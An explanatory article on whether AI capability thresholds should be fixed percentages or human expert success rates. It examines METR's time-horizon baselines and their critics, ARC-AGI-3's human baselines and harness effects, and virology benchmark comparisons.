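# Human expert success rates as the standard for what AI systems can do

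## Two ways to decide that an AI system can do a task

An evaluator who wants to know whether an AI system "can do" a task first has to decide how often it must succeed. The more usual way is to pick a percentage, most often 50% or 80%, and check whether the system reaches it. Another is to use the human expert success rate, which is the share of attempts in which skilled people meet the task's stated criterion. This rate can be low on hard tasks, because professionals miss bugs, misread the problem, run out of time or give up.

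Language models choose their words partly at random, and an AI agent (a language model with tools, such as a command line, that works through a task in many steps) can take a different route on each attempt. It may repair a program once and then fail at the same repair with identical instructions, so evaluators need a rule for saying whether it can do a task. They therefore have systems attempt each task several times. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, typically has each model attempt each of its roughly 230 tasks eight times and marks every attempt pass or fail. The success rate is the share of attempts, at one task or across a set of tasks, that meet the stated criterion.

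An AI system's success rate across a set of tasks does not show how likely it is to succeed at any particular one. For example, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had an overall success rate of roughly one half on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time at about a third of those tasks, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that METR updates with new results.

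Under a fixed threshold, an AI system can do a task if its success rate *a* is at least a set percentage *c*, regardless of how often people succeed. Under a human-relative threshold, the system can do the task if *a* is at least *h*, the success rate of a stated group of people. The two rules give different results only when *a* falls between *c* and *h*, which often happens on hard tasks.

### One system, one four-hour task

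Suppose an AI system succeeds in 60% of attempts at a task that takes about four hours, and skilled professionals succeed in 45%. (These figures are invented and assume enough attempts to rule out luck.) The system fails an 80% rule but passes a 50% rule and the human-relative rule. If the professionals instead succeeded in 90% of attempts, the system would fail the human-relative rule, and its results under the other two rules would stay the same.

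| Rule | Professionals succeed in 45% | Professionals succeed in 90% |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% of attempts | System fails | System fails |
| At least 50% of attempts | System passes | System passes |
| At least as often as the professionals | System passes | System fails |

Only the human-relative verdict changes, although nothing about the system has.

If professionals succeed at a task 45% of the time, they fail even the 50% rule, so an evaluator who applied the fixed rules to them too would have to conclude that skilled professionals cannot do a task from their own field. When professionals succeed 90% of the time, the 50% rule passes a system that fails four times as often as the people it might replace.

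The LessWrong post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for the human-relative rule, as does the discussion of it in *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*. Both object mainly that success thresholds such as 50% and 80% have no known connection to what people achieve. Extending the pattern in METR's own data on people gives a human success rate of about 3% on tasks a month long. By this reasoning, an AI system should not need a 50% success rate on such tasks to count as human-level.

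An obvious objection is that people regularly finish month-long projects. The author replies that nobody knows what a month-long task on METR's scale would look like. It might be a string of routine jobs, or it might be closer to proving a difficult theorem. That seems fair, but the same uncertainty also weakens the 3% figure, which is extrapolated far beyond the evidence because METR timed people on tasks of less than a day. The author also concedes a more immediate problem. METR itself regards its data on human success as poor, because the people had weak incentives to keep trying, and a threshold based on human success is less demanding when people make less effort.

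With a fixed threshold, nobody has to pay professionals to spend days on tasks they may fail, and the standard stays the same across tasks and years. Fixed thresholds also suit users who already know how reliable a system must be for a job. In a note on the limits of its measurements, METR (2026) points out that some tasks, where errors are costly and hard to spot, need success rates of 98% or more before automating them is worthwhile.

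The percentages in common use don't come from any such calculation, though. The note's author, who helped devise METR's best-known measure, describes the 80% version as "kind of an afterthought". Very high success rates are also hard to measure. The author estimates that testing for 99% would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, a perfect system would score only 98% and fail the test.

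### The time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known fixed threshold, METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI system is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR pays skilled people to attempt a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then has the AI system attempt the same tasks repeatedly. Success tends to fall as tasks get longer, so METR fits a smooth success curve to the results and finds the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, or through 80% for the 80% time horizon.

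Raising the required success rate shortens the time horizon. METR's results for GPT-5 gave a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). The 80% horizon was about five and a half times shorter, which is within the range of four to six times that Kwa and colleagues found. So GPT-5 could do one-hour software tasks if the required success rate was 50%, but not if it was 80%.

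The name misleads people. The two hours in a "two-hour horizon" are the time a person needs for the task, and a system that succeeds is usually several times faster. METR suggests thinking of that person as a new hire or a freelancer, someone competent who has never seen the project before, so the horizon does not cover everything that an experienced employee does in two hours.

This measure uses human attempts to determine how long a task takes. For most tasks, METR averages the times of the people who succeeded and leaves out those who failed. It uses the geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few very slow attempts. Suppose nine in ten professionals complete one task and two in ten complete another, and the successful ones need four hours in both cases. METR would rate both as four-hour tasks and require the same 50% success rate from an AI system on each. A human-relative rule would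 require 90% on the first and 20% on the second.

On some tasks, human results help define success. METR's collection includes a few eight-hour machine learning research problems that produce a score but have no natural pass mark. For these, Kwa and colleagues counted an AI attempt as a success if it matched the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. The required success rate was still 50%.

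The time horizon grew out of an idea that was closer to a human-relative rule. Kwa and colleagues trace it to Richard Ngo, who in 2023 proposed describing an AI system by the time limit up to which it outperforms most human experts at most tasks. A "one-month AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would beat most knowledgeable people who had a month to do the same task. Kwa and colleagues also use human time, but they require the AI system to reach a set success rate rather than to outperform people.

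The time horizon has become harder to interpret as systems have improved. In December 2025, METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to its published results. According to METR's note on limits, the model's 50% horizon was about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for the next version, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally because the task collection had few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had only guesses at how long a person would need.

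The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It includes both kinds of judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, a judgement that doesn't compare the models with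 people. METR also had models score philosophical arguments and found that they did worse than humans.

### What a human-relative rule has to specify

To judge whether an AI system succeeds "as often as people do," evaluators need a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same tasks that the AI system gets. A person who attempts the tasks for this purpose is a baseliner. The reference group is the set of people whose results set the standard, which might be professionals in the field or adults in general. Evaluators must make four choices to get from these people's results to a verdict on the AI system.

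A human success rate depends on who is measured. METR's baseliners are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the same idea to a machine learning benchmark, instead specifies a median AI researcher and uses a language model to estimate how long that researcher would take. It acknowledges that its horizons are not directly comparable with METR's. Speed can also vary widely within one profession. When METR gave contractors some repairs to its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. When a task has a deadline, people who work too slowly fail it, so differences in speed also affect success rates.

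Human success rates also depend on the test conditions. The professionals' 45% in the invented example means little unless we know whether they had four hours or a week, what tools they could use and what they stood to gain by persisting. METR generally gives people the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. But on its eight-hour research problems, the baseliners could also use AI assistance, which the WeirdML baseline rules out. A person working with a language model sets a different standard from a person working alone, and it is not obvious which standard "human performance" should refer to today.

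The evaluator also has to decide which results count. Suppose the 45% came from 100 attempts, and that in 30 of the 55 failures the person quit early because another task paid better. Without those 30, the professionals' success rate is 45 out of 70, or 64%, and the system, still at 60%, now fails. Neither including nor excluding such attempts is neutral, since some people quit because they are bored and others because they are stuck, and the record may not show which. A similar choice affects the time horizon, even though its pass rate is fixed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts when estimating task lengths raises AI systems' horizons by 28% to 47%. The evaluator must also choose between the average baseliner, the median one and the best. Ngo's "most human experts" amounts to choosing the median, and a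 system can beat the median expert while performing far worse than the top tenth.

The last choice is how to compare the two success rates. An evaluator could compare them task by task or average them over a whole set of tasks. With averages, an AI system could equal the professionals overall while failing a third of the tasks every time. A gap as small as 60% against 58% may be due to chance, so the rule also has to specify whether "at least as often" refers to the observed rates or to a difference too large for chance to explain. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares success rates across the whole range of task lengths. It fits one success curve to the people and another to the AI system, and defines the system's horizon as the task length at which the curves cross, up to which the system is more reliable than the people.

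## How METR measured human success on software tasks

METR collected human attempts at tasks to find out how long the tasks take. The success rates are a by-product, and METR doesn't regard them as a good measure of what skilled people can do. People succeeded in about 95% of attempts at tasks that take under a minute and roughly 62% of attempts at a varied set of longer tasks. They succeeded less than half the time on many of the longest tasks. Whether these figures can serve as a standard for AI systems depends on whom METR hired, how it paid them and which attempts it counted.

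### The tasks, the people and the pay

Kwa and colleagues used three collections of tasks. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours, from looking up a fact on Wikipedia to making a financial program run 30 times faster. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems of eight hours each. For the shortest tasks, METR wrote SWAA ("software atomic actions"), a set of 66 single-step questions that take between one and 30 seconds. One question is which of four files is most likely to contain a password.

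Outside contractors attempted the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and the software engineers had more experience than the machine learning and cybersecurity specialists. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026), Rein, one of the paper's co-authors, said that timing people chosen at random would not give useful figures, because they don't do this kind of work. METR therefore looked for people with reasonable expertise in each field.

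The contractors worked on Vivaria, the same software platform that ran the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to catch cheating. METR's recruitment notice, *Contractor Software Engineers*, required no formal credentials, but applicants had to complete a paid trial task. The notice allowed contractors to search the internet but not to use language models. They could take breaks whenever they liked, but otherwise METR timed them and expected them to work swiftly.

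In the notice, METR offered $100 an hour, a rate it had recently raised, plus two bonuses. Anyone who completed a task earned $50 times the average number of hours baseliners took to finish it. The fastest person to succeed earned a further $100 times the same average. If nobody succeeded, the baseliners shared the bonus equally.

METR changed these arrangements for the other two collections, RE-Bench and SWAA. On RE-Bench, contractors were told to score as high as they could within eight hours, whereas on HCAST they had to reach a target score. METR's own staff answered the SWAA questions in a purpose-built web app, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt, which is too much for a task that takes two seconds.

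### How often people succeeded

| Collection | Task length | Who attempted it | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 1 to 30 seconds | METR staff | 249 | 236 (95%) |
| HCAST | 1 minute to 30 hours | Contractors | About 460 | 286 (about 62%) |
| RE-Bench | 8 hours | Contractors | Roughly 100 | No target score |

The HCAST figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text reports the same 286 successes but 558 attempts, probably because it combines HCAST with RE-Bench while the appendix covers HCAST alone. RE-Bench would then account for the roughly 100 extra attempts but add no successes, because the contractors had no target score to reach. Dividing 286 by 558 gives 51%, but that would count every RE-Bench attempt as a failure.

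The true success rate is probably somewhat above 62%. Kwa and colleagues arrived at 286 successful attempts by removing failed attempts, attempts at tasks outside their selection, and attempts with other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. They do not say how many of the roughly 174 removed attempts belong in each group. If 40 were removed for reasons other than failure, people succeeded in 286 of 420 attempts, or 68%.

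The 62% is also a rate across attempts, not tasks, so a task that many people tried counts for more than one that a single contractor tried and abandoned. METR had about three successful attempts per HCAST task on average, but 21 of the tasks had no usable human time.

### Design choices that fixed the rate in advance

The 95% human success rate on SWAA, the set of very short tasks, is partly due to how METR chose the questions. METR drafted 71, had three or four staff members answer each one, and dropped every question that more than one person failed, which left 66. This is a reasonable way to remove confusing questions, but it also removes any question that half the staff got wrong. An AI system that scores 90% on SWAA is therefore being compared with people on a set that excludes the questions they did worst on. On the questions that asked for a missing word or number, people could also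 keep trying until they got it right or chose to skip.

RE-Bench's pass mark lowers the human success rate because it is the contractors' average score, so some of them must fail unless they all score the same. How many fail depends on how the scores are spread. If five contractors score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.3, the average is 0.5 and four of the five fail. An AI system that matched the median contractor, at 0.3, would also fail. The contractors' access to AI tools may have raised the pass mark further.

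METR also set the target scores on the HCAST tasks that award partial credit, so a more lenient target would have produced more human successes. All of this matters little for timing people, but it matters a great deal for using the success rates as a standard, as *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* does when it fits curves to these data.

### Why METR timed only the successful attempts

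Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for leaving failed attempts out of a task's measured length. Working out how the chance of success on each task rises with time would have taken far more attempts than METR could collect. They also wanted to exclude failures with causes irrelevant to AI systems, such as a contractor getting bored.

Rein told Filan that including failures would be desirable, since a failure by someone with reasonable expertise is evidence that a task is hard. He suggested survival analysis, which medical researchers use when they stop observing some patients before the event they are studying occurs. If a contractor gave up after three hours, researchers would record that the task would have taken that person more than three hours. Rein thought METR would need more people per task to use this information well. Including failures would also raise the measured task lengths,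 according to METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons.

Leaving out failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* illustrates this with two imaginary tasks. One takes people between one and 10 hours and the other between one and 100, with every duration in each range equally likely. Contractors mostly stopped at about eight hours, so the successful times for both tasks would run from one to eight hours. METR would rate both as tasks of about four hours, even though 78% of people would finish the first within eight hours and only 7% would finish the second.

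Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this bias makes AI systems look less capable than they are. A system that solves the 100-hour task is credited with solving only a four-hour task. They expect the bias to be worst on long tasks, where people often succeeded less than half the time.

Filan also worried that a measure based on successful times overlooks expertise. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation each take a couple of minutes for people who can do them. Far fewer people can solve the equation, but the measure would treat the two tasks as equally hard. Rein replied that METR wants to separate expertise from length. Language models already answer science questions that few people can, yet still fail at longer, more ordinary jobs, and he thinks a measure of length may be closer to the number of steps a task needs.

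That is a good defence of the time horizon, but it doesn't support a human-relative rule, which depends on how many people in the reference group can do the task at all.

Other features of the baselining make tasks look longer than they are. METR staff watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the recordings, people spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had forgotten, such as how to forward a network port. METR acknowledges on its results page that its figures probably overstate how long an expert would take, because the contractors knew much less about each task than someone doing similar work in their own job. This error has the opposite effect to the one from omitted failures, but nobody has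 shown that the two cancel out.

### The 1.5-hour human time horizon

METR also calculated a 50% time horizon for the contractors themselves, which was about 1.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues had expected around eight hours, since METR paid contractors for up to eight hours per task. If a typical competent person needs eight hours for a task, about half of competent people should finish it in that time.

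Taken at face value, this means that AI systems overtook skilled professionals in 2025, since the same paper gives OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, would be well ahead of the professionals if their horizon is 1.5 hours, but well behind them if it is eight.

Kwa and colleagues think the 1.5 hours is artificially low and warn against comparing it directly with the horizons of AI systems. They say many of the failures seemed to come from missing expertise, contractors giving up for unclear reasons such as boredom or an interruption, or the way METR paid them.

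The bonus formulas show how the pay could have this effect. Take a task that baseliners finish in four hours on average. A contractor who succeeds in four hours earns $400 in wages and a $200 bonus, or $150 an hour. One who works for four hours and fails earns only the basic $100 an hour, unless everyone else fails too. A contractor who suspects after 30 minutes that the task is too hard does better by guessing or quitting and moving on to an easier one. This suited METR, which wanted as many successful times as possible for its money. But it means that some failures were recorded because contractors guessed or quit to earn more.

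This explanation is convincing but incomplete, because Kwa and colleagues describe the irrelevant failures only as "a substantial fraction" of the total and do not say how many people quit for each reason. Without those counts, nobody can correct the 1.5-hour figure. Better-motivated people would probably have reached somewhere between 1.5 and eight hours.

If a contractor failed because the task lay outside their field, the failure doesn't show that experts find the task hard. But unlike a failure caused by poor incentives, it does show that METR's sample wasn't made up entirely of experts in the tasks they attempted. The times for successful attempts came from that same sample, so they can't be treated as purely expert times either.

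AI systems also give up early, but their abandoned attempts counted as failures. Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed attempts by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and attributed 16 to premature abandonment, meaning that the model stopped partway and submitted nonsense or submitted an answer without checking it. For GPT-4, the count was 8 out of 31. One can defend treating people differently, since a contractor who left for a better-paid task might well have finished the first one, while the model had no other task to leave for. But people lose interest in their ordinary jobs too, so removing every case of boredom from the human record means comparing AI systems with people who never get bored.

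### Contractors against maintainers

METR ran a small experiment that shows how much familiarity with a project matters. It took five recent issues (requests for a fix or an improvement) from one of its own software projects and split one in two. It recorded how long the project's maintainers needed for each and had outside contractors try some of the same work. Maintainers scored the results as they would judge any proposed change to their code. A change they could accept as it stood scored 1.0, one with trivial flaws scored 0.75, one that needed small corrections before they could accept it scored 0.25, and one that needed a fundamental rewrite scored 0.

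| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1.0 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes (slightly different version) | 1.0 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

The maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. On issue 8, a statistical calculation, the maintainer also did better work, scoring 1.0 against the contractor's 0.25. The contractors succeeded on three of the four issues if success means a change the maintainers would accept, and on two if it means flawless work. Four attempts are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that one skilled professional can fail at an issue that another finds routine.

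The contractors often didn't know the tools or methods that the project used and had to look them up. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 knew the tools but struggled to work within a large existing project. Issue 11, which required simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the models did not complete it in about 30 attempts. Overall, the models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. This is why METR compares its human standard to a new hire.

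The human success rate on work that needs a reviewer's judgement also depends partly on who the reviewer is. When METR had several people score the same work, the maintainers' scores correlated at 88% to 91% and the contractors' at only 50% to 60%.

### Witkin's criticism and the replies

The harshest criticism of these baselines is *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin's essay in the online publication Transformer. Witkin first criticises the sample. The HCAST team recruited mainly through the professional networks of METR's employees, and 140 people made 563 attempts, about four each. That left the time-horizon paper with completion times from around three successful attempts per task, often by the same people. Witkin argues that one cannot generalise from a few acquaintances of METR staff to software engineers in general, let alone to "humans", the word METR uses in its publicity.

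He is right about that word. METR's more careful descriptions refer to skilled professionals, but a sample from one social network may not represent them either. The recruitment notice reached somewhat further, since it appeared on a New Zealand website for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, but this is still a narrow circle with a strong interest in AI. It's hard to say whether the selection raises or lowers the success rate, because graduates of leading universities may do better than ordinary professionals, but people working outside their speciality do worse.

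Witkin also criticizes METR for paying contractors by the hour while measuring how long they took. Only the fastest person received a bonus for speed, so the average contractor earned more by working slowly.

Working slowly raises a contractor's earnings per task but lowers their earnings per hour. In the four-hour example, someone who stretches the work to six hours receives $800 instead of $600, but their hourly earnings fall from $150 to about $133 because the bonus for success stays roughly the same. Going slowly therefore earns a contractor more if they have no other tasks to move on to, but less if they have plenty. METR also blames the pay scheme for making people quit too soon. The two complaints could both be right if contractors lingered on tasks that were going well and dropped those that were going badly. The successful times would then be too long and the success rate too low.

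Witkin also uses the maintainer comparison and the 50 recordings to argue that the contractors lacked relevant expertise. He quotes the HCAST team's remark that people at work mostly attempt tasks that they and their employers are very confident they can complete. This may be the essay's most important point about human success rates. Employers assign work to people who can do it, whereas METR gave contractors tasks that sometimes matched their skills only loosely. Professionals therefore probably succeed more often in an ordinary week than the baseliners did, even on equally difficult work.

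METR did not comment on the essay before publication. Others most often reply that the baselines may all be wrong in the same way, which would make AI systems' estimated horizons too long or too short but would not affect the estimated speed of progress. Kwa and colleagues argue similarly in the paper that their forecast would hold even if the measurements were wrong by a factor of ten.

Witkin answers that the errors are probably not uniform. A specialist can't do very short tasks much faster than a contractor, but might finish a contractor's eight-hour task in one hour. Correcting for this would narrow the range of task lengths and make progress look slower.

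METR's January 2026 note addresses errors of this kind. METR's task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so an error that grows with length should make little difference to the long-run trend. Suppose the times are accurate for the shortest tasks and three times too long for the longest, with the error growing steadily in between. The true range would then be about 3,300-fold, and a measured doubling time of seven months would really be about eight. But recent AI systems differ mainly on the longer tasks. If the same threefold error built up over a range of only 100-fold, a measured doubling time of seven months would really be more than nine. The note acknowledges a version of this point, crediting METR's Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

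Witkin also objects that METR's confidence intervals treat the human times as exact. ErnestScribbler later tested the effect of including the uncertainty in human times. The intervals for AI systems' horizons became 14% wider, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less secure than the doubling time, since an error in human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

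In the comments on the essay, one reader argued that the graph clearly contains some information, so people should learn something from it. The reader suggested that Witkin predict how a different sample, paid differently, would perform, so that someone could check. Witkin answered that he does mean people should learn nothing from it, except that it is decent evidence that AI is improving at software engineering, which he says nobody doubts. He also doesn't accept similar trends on other benchmarks as support, because many of those benchmarks rely on guesses about how long tasks take humans, and AI companies train their models hard for all of them.

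Witkin's conclusion about the trend is too strong, because the doubling time changes little in ErnestScribbler's tests. His criticisms are a bigger problem for the human success rate. The trend still holds if every task length is wrong by the same factor, but a human-relative threshold is the human success rate itself, so any error in that rate directly affects whether an AI system is judged to meet the threshold.

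### Baselines since 2025

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 tasks, compared with 6 of the earlier 14. It revised the human times of 26 existing tasks but published no new human success rate.

For the remaining long tasks, METR relies on estimates, which the HCAST contributor says can be unreliable. Nobody completed the contributor's task under METR's official conditions, so the estimate rested mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both earned more if the number was higher. METR's data list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

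Estimates are less accurate than measurements on average, though the gap is smaller than this example suggests. In a March 2026 analysis, METR found that 80% of single human attempts came within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. When the contributor removed every estimated task from the original data, the trend hardly changed, possibly because AI systems at the time almost never solved those tasks, so errors in their length had little effect. Such errors would now matter more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the enlarged collection as nearly saturated, meaning that the best systems can already do most of it.

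Cost is the main obstacle to better data. In a reply to the contributor, one of the paper's authors said METR had spent more than $150,000 on baselining. The author wished METR had human times for every task but expected METR to move to a different way of judging safety before it got them. Finding people who will work without AI may also be getting harder. In a separate METR trial of how much AI speeds up software developers, some developers refused to take part, or held back certain work, because they expected AI to make that work faster.

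The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues includes an appendix on baselining and estimating difficulty. Newsroom America describes the human times for the update's longer tasks as estimates, which suggests that the hardest part of the scale still depends heavily on judgement. Nine days after the update, ErnestScribbler was still asking METR for data that would show whether stronger baseliners had worked on the harder tasks.

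## Turning a spread of human results into one standard

People who attempt the same tasks rarely get the same results, so an evaluator who wants a single human standard has to choose how to set it. The standard could be the average, the median (the middle result when all are ranked), a high percentile, the best result or the score of a group's joint answer.

Suppose five experts take a ten-question test and get 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9 questions right. The median expert scores 40%, the average is 46% and the best expert scores 90%. If the experts know different things, each question may have had a correct answer from at least one of them, which would give the group a combined score of 100%. An AI system that scores 45% beats the median expert and narrowly misses the average, but gets only half the best expert's score. Whether it counts as human-level depends on which of these numbers the evaluator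 uses as the standard.

### What "100% solvable by humans" means

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games, called environments, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 to test how well AI systems learn something new. A player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each environment has several levels, and a player solves it by completing all of them.

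ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Each participant had one attempt at each environment they saw. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every environment they solved. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives slightly different totals of 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate environments.

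About ten people tried each candidate environment, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them solved it independently. ARC Prize bases its claim that humans can solve 100% of the environments on this rule. The claim is true in the sense that someone can solve each environment, but it doesn't follow that most people can, or that any one person could solve them all. The average participant tried only about nine.

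ARC Prize also published the results for the 25 public environments. People solved them in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. One environment, with 54 attempts and 15 successes, lowers this figure, and giving every environment equal weight raises it to 45%. All ten people who tried the easiest environment solved it, while 2 of 14 solved the hardest.

| Standard | Public environments that meet it |
|---|---|
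| At least two people solved it | 25 of 25 |
| At least half of the players solved it | 10 of 25 |
| More than half of the players solved it | 6 of 25 |
| Every player solved it | 1 of 25 |

The two-person rule is easy to meet. If every member of the public had a 20% chance of solving an environment, there would be a 62% chance that at least two people in a panel of ten would solve it. A larger panel would raise that chance without making the environment any easier.

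The 42% is also an imperfect measure of what people can do. The public environments are meant as an accessible introduction. The paper describes the 110 private ones, which ARC Prize uses for official scores, as significantly harder for both people and AI systems, so the human success rate on those is probably lower. But solving an environment is a strict criterion. On the hardest public one, four of the 12 people who failed had completed eight of its nine levels.

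Some people also gave up quickly. Participants had about 20 minutes for each environment, but half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes. Most of the pay was a flat fee, so participants earned little extra by persisting. ARC Prize excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games and abandoned hard ones to try more of the easy ones. METR suspects its contractors did something similar. More determined players would probably have solved more than 42%.

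The previous version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, had a similar gap between what at least one person can solve and what most people can solve. According to a survey of the field, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), panels of people solved 100% of its tasks, while the average test-taker scored 60%. The survey calls them expert panels, but the foundation's paper describes the participants as untrained. The panels reached 100% because they combined many people's successes, not because their members were unusually skilled.

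### From the second-best player to the median

The official ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions an AI system needs on each level with a human baseline, rather than using these success rates. If the baseline is *h* actions and the system takes *a*, its efficiency is *h*/*a*, which ARC Prize caps at 1.15 and then squares. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, one that needs ten times as many gets 1%, and one that never completes the level gets 0%. Later levels count for more in an environment's score, and the total score is the average across environments.

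Until April 2026, *h* was the number of actions taken by the second-best human player on that level. ARC Prize then switched to the median player, partly because an unlucky early choice on at least one level could make the lowest possible count impossible to reach. ARC Prize also raised the cap on efficiency from 1.00 to 1.15, so that a very good player could make up for one poor level.

A change like this could greatly alter an AI system's score for a single level, though ARC Prize put the net effect of its two changes at only half a percentage point, for people and AI systems alike. If the second-best player needed 20 actions, the median player 30 and the system 40, the system's score for that level would rise from 25% to 56%.

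The effect on AI systems is small because their scores were so low to begin with. The best score at the benchmark's release was 0.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so even doubling it would have added only half a point. The way ARC Prize calculates the median probably also contributes. It ranks only the players who completed the level, and if their number is even, it takes the less efficient of the middle two. So if only two or three people completed a level, the median player is the second-best player, and the baseline stays the same. Going by the published results, this was the case on the final level of five of the 25 public environments.

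The "median human" in this benchmark is the median among people who succeeded. In one public environment, ten of the 13 players never completed the last level, and their failures don't affect that level's baseline. If ARC Prize ranked all 13, the median player would be someone who failed, and an AI system would beat that player by completing the level at any speed. METR made a similar choice when it timed only successful attempts.

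An AI system must now complete every level to score 100%, but it can be less efficient than the median player on a few of them, because the higher cap lets it offset those with more efficient levels. ARC Prize's statement that 100% means beating every level at or above the median player's efficiency is therefore slightly too strict.

The average person falls far short of this standard. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates from the official game records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public environments. Testers got nothing for levels they didn't complete, and squaring reduced their scores on levels where they were slow. An AI system that scored 48% would therefore match the average tester, although the score looks like only half of human performance.

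### AI scores under two test set-ups

AI systems have gone from below 1% to 100% in eight months, but their scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a second one, the Provider Adapter.

The standard harness is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes a model writes between moves. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the record when it gets long. OpenAI runs its models this way in its own products.

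OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July, when the software discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, its GPT-5.6 Sol model's score on the public environments rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The average tester scored 48%, so the model went from about a quarter of human performance to about four fifths.

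ARC Prize defends the standard harness as the fairest way to compare models from different companies, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But the Provider Adapter seems more appropriate for comparing models with people, because the human testers could remember what they had just been thinking and did not have to work from notes. The testers had no scratch pad and could not run code, so ARC Prize treats a further experiment, in which GPT-6 Astra wrote its own programs to solve the games, as a test of the model and its tools together.

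With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed similar scores for newer models: 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra needed the special set-up for its perfect score (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

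How the standard-harness results compare with human performance still depends on which human standard is used. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, well below the median successful player but above the average tester's 48%. The testers' figure comes from the easier public games and the model's from private ones, so its real lead over the average tester was probably larger.

### An average virologist and a percentile of virologists

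The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test are about what went wrong in a laboratory experiment, or what to do next. SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, developed the test from problems that 68 virologists had faced in their own work. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3, a leading model in 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test. The model also outperformed 94% of the experts.

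| Model | Score on the whole test | Share of experts it outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
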